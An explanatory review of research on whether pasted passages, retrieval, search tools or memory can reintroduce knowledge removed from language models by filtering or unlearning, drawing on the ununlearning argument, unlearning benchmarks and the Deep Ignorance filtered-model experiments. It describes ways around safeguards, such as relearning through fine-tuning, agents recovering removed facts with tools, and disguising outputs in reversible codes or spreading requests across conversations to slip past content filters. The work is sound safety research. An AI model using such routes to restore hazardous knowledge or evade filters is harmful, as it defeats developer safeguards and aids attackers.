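# Can retrieved documents restore knowledge removed from a language model by data filtering or unlearning?

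## How knowledge is taken out of a model and how documents can put it back

A large language model picks up facts from its training documents as it learns to predict text. It stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove facts that are private, under copyright, or useful for building weapons. They can keep the relevant documents out of the training data (filtering), or train the model on everything and then alter it until it no longer produces those facts (machine unlearning). Both methods act on the weights, but a model in use also processes whatever its users and the surrounding software put in its prompt, such as uploaded files, search results, and notes from earlier conversations. Any of these can contain the removed facts.

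A harmless example of the problem comes from *TOFU*, for which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors so that researchers could teach a model about them and then try to make it forget some. Suppose a model has successfully forgotten one of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A user asks how Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French writing, and the model can't answer. The user then pastes in a few lines of biography that mention his years growing up in Kuwait City, and asks again. The answer is now in the prompt, so a model that can still use the text it is given can answer, even though its weights haven't changed.

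A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, with nothing supplied in the prompt. A developer can remove this knowledge, but a user can supply it again in the prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) test unlearned models both without a passage containing the removed knowledge (a closed-book test) and with one (an open-book test). They call an unlearned model's ability to use the passage contextual utility, and they want to protect it, since people may well want help with their own records after a company has erased those records from the model. For hazardous biology, the same ability weakens the safeguard.

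### Taking knowledge out

Filtering happens before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that might help with a biological attack. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched every training document for those terms. More than nine in ten documents contained too few to matter and went straight into the training data. A small classifier scored the rest by content, and the team dropped those that scored above a threshold. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set, including harmless ones. Tightening the filter keeps out hazardous text that a looser one would let through, but the model also loses some ordinary biology. A developer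 who later wants a different filter has to train the model again.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer specifies a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. Unlearning is exact when the result matches a model trained without the forget set. Because training involves chance, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a match as unlearning and training without the forget set producing the same distribution of possible weights. Agreement on test questions does not establish such a match.

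The straightforward way to achieve exact unlearning is to delete the forget set and retrain from scratch, which costs too much to do on request for a large model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes procedures that give the same guarantee with less retraining, but a developer has to build them into the original training run, so they can't be applied to a model trained without them. The paper also points out that retraining removes only the deleted data, so an idea can remain in the data that is left. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Deciding what belongs in the forget set is much harder for a subject like "knowledge that helps with bioweapons" than for one person's medical file.

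Most unlearning of language models is therefore approximate. The developer trains the model a little further, in a way that should push it towards the behaviour of a model that never saw the forget set. Xu and colleagues write the usual objective as a weighted sum. In simplified notation it is:

J(θ) = a · F(θ) + b · R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, which the extra training adjusts to make J small. The forget term F shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term R, normally the ordinary training loss on the retain set, stays small as long as the model keeps its other abilities. The nonnegative numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms. Some methods add a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

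The methods differ mostly in F. Gradient ascent sets F to minus the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so minimizing J makes the model's predictions there as bad as possible. That loss can grow without limit, and the damage can spread to the model's writing in general. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler because it weakens the updates from an example once the model gives it a much lower probability than the original model did. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the network's internal activity on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps its activity on retain-set text close to the original values. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) puts NPO and RMU in separate families and adds a third, in which the model learns to reject questions about the target.

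A low value of J means that the model does badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, but the facts may still be in the weights. Residual knowledge is whatever remains there and can be recovered with a suitable prompt or some further training. Neither term of the objective covers prompts that contain the removed fact, so a model with a low J may use a supplied passage well, ignore it, or produce gibberish when the forgotten name appears.

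### How documents put it back

The simplest way to give a model a document is to put its text in the prompt. A user can paste in a passage or upload a file, which the software converts to text. Either way, a person has already found the right document.

Retrieval-augmented generation automates the search for relevant documents. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, selects the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A company that connects a filtered model to a library of virology papers therefore puts back the virology that filtering removed, even if it didn't intend to.

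With a search tool, the model does more of this work itself. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a search query, software runs the query and adds the results to the prompt, and the model keeps searching or opening pages until it writes a final answer. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tool-mediated recovery" for cases where an agent recovers a fact this way after unlearning suppressed it. The paper considers a developer who releases an unlearned model to which somebody else attaches the tools, so the developer can't control what the model can look up. Unlike pasted text, this route requires the agent to write a useful query, and a model that has lost a subject may also have lost the words to search for it.

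An assistant with persistent memory saves notes about a user or a task and loads them into later prompts, so a document from one conversation can shape an answer weeks later, after the document itself is gone. Xu and colleagues give the example of an old address that is copied from a record into a summary of the user's profile, and from there into a stored response. Deleting the record leaves the address in both the summary and the response.

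All of these routes are forms of reintroduction: the removed knowledge arrives through the prompt and the weights stay as they were.

### Reading, remembering and retraining

Papers on unlearning often use "relearning" for processes that have little in common. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), for instance, lists "in-context relearning" and "relearning through fine-tuning" as separate tests. This section distinguishes three processes.

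In *reintroduction through context*, the prompt contains the answer, as it did with Al-Kuwaiti's biography. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) coined the title term for this. Their definition includes knowledge that a model never had, so they argue that even exact unlearning cannot prevent it.

*Recovery of residual knowledge* does not require the answer to be in the prompt, because it is still in the model's weights. A rephrased question, a hint, or some training on other text may bring it out. *BLUR* (2025) includes a test that fine-tunes an unlearned model (trains it a little more) on text that does not contain the forgotten answers, then checks whether the model's answers move back towards those it gave before unlearning. If specific forgotten facts reappear, the new text cannot have supplied them.

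*New training on the removed material* writes the knowledge into the weights again. Someone who has downloaded a filtered model can fine-tune it on virology papers, and the model can then answer virology questions with no document in the prompt. Given enough text, this would work even on a model that retained nothing about the subject. New learning and residual recovery can also occur together. To distinguish them, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes training the unlearned model on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. A gain on the part used for training may be new learning, while a gain on the withheld part suggests that the old knowledge was still there.

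Reintroduction and residual recovery are harder to tell apart, because one document can cause both. Suppose an unlearned model gets the biography and answers correctly. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or the passage's mention of the man and his city may have revived an association that unlearning had only suppressed. Both would produce the same score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) studies this overlap by placing paragraphs or sample questions before the target question to test whether related context can "nudge" suppressed knowledge back out.

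Running the same test on a model that never saw the material helps separate knowledge the passage revives from knowledge the model reads in it. Such a model has nothing to revive, so any gain from the passage comes from reading it. If the unlearned model gains more from the same passage, the excess suggests residual knowledge. The contrast is sharper when the passage stays on topic but omits the answer. A never-exposed model will still get some questions right by guessing or by working from related facts (Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers). Because a single correct answer could arise this way, the comparison has to be between success rates over many questions.

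Leaving out this control can lead to quite wrong conclusions. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an attack that adds specially optimized numerical inputs to the prompt. The attack drew the "forgotten" text even from models that had never trained on it. Filtered models have never trained on the removed material, apart from whatever the filter missed, so they are better suited to studying reintroduction. Experiments on unlearned models need a separately trained control, and many lack one.

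### The benchmarks

With TOFU, that control takes little compute to train. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of the 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then have it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the set). Since the authors appear nowhere else, a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors has had no training data about the forgotten ones, and Maini and colleagues use such models as their standard for successful unlearning. The test is less realistic, however, because the facts are short and trivial and the model learns them in a brief round of fine-tuning, whereas hazardous knowledge would come from many scattered documents in pretraining.

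*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, drawn from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. In the books version, the model should lose the novels but keep what a fan wiki says about them. The benchmark's six criteria include verbatim copying, privacy leakage and the preservation of other abilities. The knowledge score matters most for supplied documents. It is based on questions about the text and uses ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words can therefore score low, and a wrong answer that shares most of the reference's words can score fairly high.

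*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can unlearn facts about 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. Its 13,131 probes are fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, and adversarial prompts such as role-play. The benchmark contains only questions that an existing open model could already answer, so that there is something to forget. It provides no forget set. The developer gets only a name, but can have the model write text about the person and then unlearn that text. Facts about celebrities are all over the web, which makes RWKU a natural choice for testing agents with search tools. It also makes it impractical to build a control model that never saw the facts, because that would require removing a celebrity from an entire pretraining corpus and training again.

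WMDP-Bio is the benchmark closest to the safety question. It is the biology part of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of expert-written, four-option multiple-choice questions. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so WMDP-Bio is a proxy. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and the team removed sensitive items. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The first half of that argument holds only when the model works from its weights alone, because a low closed-book score doesn't measure what the same model can do with the relevant papers in its prompt.

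A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore also report results on a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could guess from the options alone.

### A measure of how much comes back

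These tests use different scales, so it is useful to express the effect of documents as a fraction. Take a treated model, meaning one whose developer used filtering or unlearning, and an untreated model that is otherwise the same. Test the treated model closed-book and open-book, and the untreated model open-book. Then:

restored share = (treated open-book − treated closed-book) ÷ (untreated open-book − treated closed-book)

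The denominator is the gap between the treated model without documents and the untreated model with them. The numerator is the part of that gap that the documents close. A restored share of 1 means that the treated model with documents does as well as the untreated model with the same documents, and 0 means that the documents made no difference. The restored share makes experiments easier to compare, but it is not a standard statistic in the field.

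In a hypothetical example, a filtered model scores 30% closed-book and 84% with the relevant passages, while the unfiltered model scores 90% with the same passages. The restored share is (84 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 0.9.

The share is misleading when the removal was weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unlearned model scores 80% closed-book and 88% open-book, against 90% for the untreated model. The share is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, even though the documents added only eight points and the model had kept most of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. With a gap of only ten points, a little noise in any of the three scores also changes the share a lot. Successful guessing on a multiple-choice test can shrink the gap too, with the same effects. The share can even be negative, if unlearning has damaged a model so badly that it does worse with the passage than without it. Researchers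 therefore need to report the raw scores alongside the share.

Two further problems are also not visible in the raw scores. For an unlearned model, the numerator combines information the model read in the passage with knowledge the passage revived, and only a control model never trained on that knowledge can separate the two. And if the passage states the answer word for word, a share near 1 shows only that the model can find and repeat a sentence. Such a score is poor evidence that the model could support a real project, which would require drawing on ten papers that each hold part of the answer and disagree on the details.

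## The argument that even perfect removal is not enough

In the paper that introduced the term "ununlearning", Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that no removal method can make a model safe by itself. They were responding to the common claim that nobody can use a model for a harmful purpose if it lacks the matching capability. They set privacy aside, because removing a person's records from a model gives her what she asked for, whatever users later type in. Removal isn't enough for a developer who wants a model that can't help with weapons, because users can supply the missing knowledge in their prompts.

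The paper is short and informal. It proves nothing and reports no experiment, so everything depends on the reasoning.

### The argument in steps

Shumailov and colleagues don't set their argument out as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Unlearning and data filtering act on a model's weights and put no limit on what its prompt contains.
2. A capable language model can learn from its prompt. Given a description of a concept or task that its training data lacked, it can often work with it. (This is in-context learning.)
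3. A description of the removed knowledge can draw on knowledge the model still has, and the developer can't remove that too without harming permitted uses.
4. Some users can write or obtain such a description.
5. So an unlearned model with the right prompt can do roughly what the original model did.
6. No method removes more than never training on the material, and a model that never trained on it can still learn from its prompt.
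7. So even perfect removal doesn't prevent forbidden use, and the developer must also control what enters the prompt and what comes out.

### Cats, tigers and zebras

To show why the developer can't simply remove more, the paper divides knowledge into axioms, which are given facts and assumptions, and theorems, which follow from them. Its toy model has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. They define three animals:

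- cat = ear + eye + tail
- tiger = cat + big + striped
- zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer forbids the concept "tiger" and removes it perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because other concepts depend on them. If a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the simpler concepts that make up "tiger", and the model would then lose a permitted animal too. Removing "big" or "striped" would also remove zebras, and removing ears, eyes or tails would also remove cats.

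The paper's more realistic example is a bomb. The developer removes every use of the word from the training data, and a user then describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name. A model that has kept enough chemistry for school essays may be able to work out the rest. Bogen and colleagues agree that a high-school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing the whole curriculum would be far too broad. (They add that a formula alone is not enough to make the molecule.)

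The toy example makes reintroduction look easier than it often is, because a tiger in that example is nothing more than its definition. No definition would tell a model where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti grew up. That fact is an axiom in the paper's terms, and once it is removed, somebody has to supply it. Much of virology consists of experimental results that also cannot be derived from definitions.

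### Supplied whole or worked out from parts

The argument therefore covers two different situations. In one, the user pastes in a passage that states the missing fact, and the model only has to read it. In the other, the prompt contains a definition or a hint, and the model infers something that neither the user nor the training data stated.

A model may be able to derive removed knowledge without a retrieved document. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model could rebuild an unlearned capability from harmless knowledge it has kept, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. They present this as an open problem and do not test it. Bogen and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a developer retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. A user then enters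 that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the person's health. The inference is a privacy problem even if it is wrong, but the chance of error makes it less useful than a document that gives the answer.

Keeping hazardous documents out of the prompt would block the pasted passage and do little against derivation.

### What the formal statement leaves open

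Shumailov and colleagues also put their claim in symbols. M is the original model, X̂ is the knowledge the developer wants gone, and M̂ is the model after unlearning. For a suitable prompt,

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the unlearned model with extra context gives about the same outputs on the forbidden material as the original model gives without that context. Here, X̂ is both the material to unlearn and the input used to compare the models.

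The ≈ sign leaves out most of what a safety team would want to know. The paper doesn't specify how to measure closeness or which questions to measure it on. It also doesn't say whether one prompt must cover the whole subject or the user may write a new one for each question. If the prompt may contain the answer, the model can satisfy the statement by copying it. Two models could also agree on what a tiger is and perform very differently on a long task about tigers. The statement compares the unlearned model with an original that has no documents, but a user could give the original the same documents, and it might then do better. The restored share uses this harder comparison, in which both models have the documents.

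Logicians have disputed a similar claim. In the standard theory of belief change, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985, "contraction" removes a sentence from a set of beliefs so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Under the theory's recovery postulate, adding the sentence back restores all the original beliefs. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) lists several critics of this postulate and several rival theories in which it fails.

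Recovery could fail if the developer also removes the concepts needed to explain the missing knowledge. If a model has lost "striped" along with "tiger", a user who tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat must also explain stripes. The more the developer removes, the more the user has to explain in the prompt. The stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested also removed harmless biology, so one hazardous paper in the prompt would not replace everything the filter took out.

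### Why perfect removal doesn't help

The argument applies to data filtering as well as exact unlearning, because ununlearning also covers knowledge that a model never had. If a user can teach a filtered model about tigers in the prompt, the same prompt should work after exact unlearning, which aims to produce the same kind of model.

Imperfect unlearning may make knowledge harder to reintroduce than perfect unlearning would, although Shumailov and colleagues say it can only make the problem worse. Approximate methods can leave residual knowledge, which helps an attacker, but they can also damage the model's ability to use a passage on the forgotten subject. Peng and colleagues found such damage in many current methods, and in the worst case a small Gemma model lost the ability entirely. The damage also hinders people who have a legitimate reason to supply such a passage.

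### Can a developer remove the parts as well?

Researchers can test whether removing the parts really ruins the zebra. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did so with an invented family. A model may forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but keep the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Under the family rules in the test, the forgotten fact follows from those two. The team counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what remains. If K is the set of facts in the model, U the facts removed and R the rules of inference, the target fact k must satisfy

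k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is everything that the remaining facts and rules imply.

The developer doesn't have to remove every supporting fact, since in this example removing either the marriage or the fatherhood breaks the inference. The experiment tested four unlearning methods on four models, using 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. Even when the target was a single fact, the methods either failed to remove enough of the supporting facts or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant ones. They did better on the larger models, though the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

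Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on bigger models, with 100 facts about the world of Harry Potter as targets. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support each target. It then picks a "minimum cut", the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. Facts the model is more confident of have more weight. The table gives their results for NPO. "Chains broken" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains. "Neighbours kept" is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

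| What the model had to forget | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours kept | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Removing all the support from Gemma changed its answer on every neighbouring fact. Its score on a reasoning test also fell to zero, so the training probably damaged more than its knowledge of Hogwarts, although its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Another unlearning method did much less damage to the same model. The minimum cut avoided the collapse but left more of the chains in place.

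The harm to the zebra is real, but its size depends on the model, the method and the choice of cut. Removal also gets harder as the number of targets grows. When Wang and colleagues went from 50 targets to 200 on Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and a field like virology has far more than 200 facts.

Neither experiment lets a user reintroduce removed knowledge. Even if a developer perfectly removed knowledge of Camila's marriage from the weights, a user could still tell the model that she is married to Xavier.

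### What the user has to bring

The argument also depends on the model's ability to learn well from its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this ability ubiquitous, but they admit that a description is not enough for every task, and they limit their conclusion to models in which the ability is strong. Experiments on filtered models can test whether it stays strong on a subject missing from training.

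A user must have the missing material to give it to the model, and might simply read it instead. This objection matters a good deal for safety claims. Bogen and colleagues describe two people who might still gain from the model. One has a recipe from elsewhere and needs help with the difficult parts. That help requires background knowledge beyond what the recipe states, which filtering may have removed from the model. The other knows almost everything and lacks a single piece that is harmless by itself, such as the details of one chemical reaction. A filter would probably have left that fact in.

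Finally, the material must exist in writing and fit in a prompt, as a one-line definition of "tiger" does. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise from combining many pieces of knowledge from different fields. They conclude that capabilities are hard to remove. By the same reasoning, capabilities should be hard to put back. A user can paste in a fact but not the laboratory judgement that experts never wrote down, and a whole field's literature may be more than a model can use at once.

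### Filtering what goes in and comes out

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need content filtering, meaning checks on users' queries and the model's responses rather than filtering of training data. These checks have to run for as long as the model is in use, because a user can try to reintroduce the material at any time.

They doubt that such checks can ever be complete, relying on *LLM Censorship* by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023). That paper starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite.

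Its next result is that a filter would have to block everything to catch every disguised output, if a user can have the model write its answer in a reversible code that the filter doesn't know. Any innocent-looking text could then be forbidden text in disguise. This assumes the model can apply any such code without mistakes. Models often make mistakes, though a code interpreter would help. A user can also ask for permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, so no single exchange contains anything to block.

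These results show that filters can't be guaranteed to work, but they don't show that filters fail against most people. Assembling the pieces takes someone who knows how they fit together.

A filter also has to recognize what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter against images of Spiderman probably has to learn what Spiderman looks like. So a developer who removes hazardous biology from the main model may have to put some of it into the classifier that guards the model. Barez and colleagues raise a related problem with the main model itself, which may fail to spot and avoid security vulnerabilities if it lacks detailed knowledge of them.

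Shumailov and colleagues also consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits. But the developer would then have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user might learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Glukhov and colleagues prefer ordinary computer security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives another reason to use access controls. Safety training teaches a model to take context into account, but the user supplies that context and can make it up. The developer therefore needs trustworthy information about the user from outside the conversation.

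Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come without these controls. Whoever runs the model has to add them, as Bogen and colleagues note, and an attacker has no reason to. The argument applies in full to these models, but its proposed remedy is mostly unavailable.

### Who is responsible, and what a developer can still claim

Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user supplies one harmless fact and the model derives something dangerous from it. They compare this to the old question of whether to blame the person who commits an act, the person who ordered it, or the maker or designer of the tool. They leave the question open and conclude only that unlearning should not be the sole means of enforcing a content policy, because different parties can supply the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues, whose team includes legal scholars, suggest that judges and regulators could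 ask whether the developer took reasonable steps, without expecting perfect results.

Later work on unlearning has mostly accepted the argument and claims less for removal. Barez and colleagues treat unlearning as one component of a wider safety system, and think it is more promising for deleting identifiable data than for controlling capabilities. Xu and colleagues separate claims about a model from claims about the system around it, including its document stores and memory. Evidence that hazardous material is gone from the weights can support a claim about the model, and that claim still holds if a user pastes the material back in. But the evidence doesn't show that the deployed system is free of the material.

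Xu and colleagues also want each removal request to state what kinds of reintroduction are allowed, since a hospital that erases patient records has different needs from a developer worried about bioweapons. Bogen and colleagues observe that tests of unlearning for safety often leave out reintroduction, and that many rely only on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

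## Experiments on models trained without the hazardous material

The argument about ununlearning assumes that a capable model can learn from its prompt about a subject missing from its training data. Filtered models allow a fairly clean test of this assumption, since they have little prior knowledge of the subject for a supplied passage to revive. The test is expensive because it requires training a language model from scratch at least twice, once with the material and once without it.

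Almost all the evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a study in which O'Brien and colleagues trained language models without the hazardous material. They work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, at the UK AI Security Institute and at the University of Oxford. They released the study in August 2025 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. They trained the models under a computing contract worth $476,000, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

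### The models and the filters

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters (weights), the same design and the same training settings. Only the data differ, so if one model knows less biology, the filter is the likely cause. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final training stage that uses a richer mix of data. Half of this mix was scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer material. The team adapted the recipe of an open model but included more science, so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for the filters' effect to be noticeable. The filtered models repeated some of their data, so they trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

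The filter's keyword list has 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, generated the candidate terms, and the team kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in papers on hazardous subjects rather than general biology. The list is still broad and includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Any two listed terms are enough to flag a document. On labelled test documents, the keyword search flagged 98% of those it was meant to catch. When the test also included ordinary web pages, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless.

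The team concentrated on two filtered models. For both, it filtered the 500-billion-token stage with the keyword rule alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. In the annealing stage, the strong filter used the keyword rule again and removed 9.36% of the documents. The weak filter passed flagged documents to the classifier and removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage. To keep the amount of science steady, the team replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that had passed the classifier. Even the weak filter was strict, since the classifier rejected any document to which it assigned more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

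### What the filtered models knew without documents

The model card (a developer's published description) for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists closed-book scores for 15 of the 18 released models. The table gives the scores for five of these models, in per cent. Two of the five also went through circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. Random guessing would score 25% on either WMDP-Bio test.

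| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 52.6 |

The two WMDP-Bio columns show results for different question formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all four options and picks a letter. In the completion format, it sees the question with one answer at a time. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and selects the answer with the highest score.

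The completion format helps guard against guessing, which is a serious problem with WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice column also helps, because it covers only the 868 questions that are not easily guessed. O'Brien and colleagues identified the other 405 using three language models, which scored between 50% and 55% on the full benchmark when shown only the answer options. The unfiltered model answered 73% of those 405 questions correctly, compared with 43% of the 868.

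Even on those 868 questions, the filtered models scored nine or ten points above chance in the multiple-choice format, but at or close to chance in the completion format. Both formats test the same subject, but only multiple choice lets a model compare the options. The extra points are therefore more likely to come from guessing based on the options than from remaining knowledge of virology.

The filter might also have lowered scores by removing quizzes along with the biology, leaving the model with less training on multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened to exclude hazardous biology. Each model gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model's lower score reflected missing knowledge rather than unfamiliarity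 with the format.

Filtering barely reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the weak-filter model scored within a tenth of a point of the unfiltered one, and the strong-filter model lost 1.7 points. The weak-filter model's higher general average comes mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves models.

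The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio set. On the 868 harder questions it scores 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scores 65%. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to remove than it would in a current commercial model.

### The open-book test

For the test with documents, the team took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of papers that experts had chosen as related to hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write one four-option question for each abstract, with the answer in the text. Claude had to reason about what would make a good question and plan it before writing. The team chose the correct letter in advance and told Claude not to always make the correct option the longest. The question could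 not mention the paper, because the same wording had to make sense without the paper.

Each model then took the test both closed-book, with only the question and options in its prompt, and open-book, with the abstract added.

The filtered models scored close to random guessing without the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues report on EleutherAI's blog that the models did much better with the abstracts and nearly matched the unfiltered model. The restored share was therefore high, though below 1, at least for the one question that each abstract answered.

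Another test in the study helps show that the gain came from reading the answer in the supplied text. Before asking WMDP-Bio questions, the team put 16 other biology questions and their answers in the prompt, so the text was on topic but did not contain the answer. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, and filtering remained especially effective in the completion format. On-topic text without the answer therefore restored little of the lost performance, while text containing the answer restored most of it. The two tests used different questions, so this comparison is looser than one that repeated the open-book test with the answer sentence deleted.

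The open-book result is more impressive if the questions were hard, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions in two ways. In the main text, they call them hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for non-experts who have it. In the prompt in the appendix, they asked Claude for PhD-level open-book exam questions that require "a deep understanding" and "solid background knowledge".

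These descriptions lead to different conclusions. If the questions were trivial with the abstract, the test measured whether a model can find a sentence and match it to an option, an ability that filtering out some biology is unlikely to destroy. If the questions needed a solid background, the filtered models must have retained enough of it, or inferred enough from the abstract, to nearly match a model trained on the whole literature. That would be a much more serious problem for filtering. The scores fit the first description better, because these are small models that did poorly on WMDP-Bio even without a filter. The small remaining gap may come from questions where background did matter. The team similarly suggests that models perform best when they combine knowledge in their weights with knowledge in the prompt. Giving the abstracts and questions to people without biology training would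 show which description is right.

The test also skipped the search. On the blog, O'Brien and colleagues compare it to retrieval-augmented generation with perfect retrieval, since the prompt always contained the right abstract and nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory. A real search tool would often do worse. (They also remark that a person could use such a tool without the model, and that a provider could open a database of hazardous papers to trusted users only.)

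### Why circuit breaking blocked the answers

In the open-book test, filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking failed to answer even when given the abstract. Since filtering alone had not prevented the answers, the difference must come from the circuit breaking.

The method works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from the text and passes to the next layer. O'Brien and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, at six of the model's 32 layers. They then trained the adapters on two kinds of text. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On hazardous text, they should turn until they are at right angles to the originals. If h is the original activation for a piece of text and h′ is the activation after training, the two goals are:

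harmless text: h′ − h → 0

hazardous text: cos(h, h′) → 0

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Later layers learned in pretraining to use information that lies along h, so they can no longer use that information once h′ is at right angles to h. RMU, described earlier, also works by redirecting activations.

The adapters scramble the network's processing based on what the text is about, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. When a user pastes in a virology abstract, the network has to process virology to read it, and the adapters disrupt that processing. Filtering leaves gaps in what the model learned but doesn't interfere with how it handles new text.

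For the same reason, a vaccine researcher with a legitimate paper would get no help from the model either. Circuit breaking destroys, by design, the contextual utility that Peng and colleagues want unlearning methods to preserve. It can also damage unrelated abilities. Adding it to the strong-filter model lowered the MMLU score from 43.2% to 39.5%, and the score on a test of everyday common sense from 55.9% to 48.0%. A variant that adds latent adversarial training avoided most of this damage, with scores of 42.1% and 56.2%. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist.

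All the passages in the open-book test were abstracts from one collection of scientific papers. The adapters have to respond to the subject of a text, and the test can't show whether they would respond less to the same facts in a lecture transcript or informal notes.

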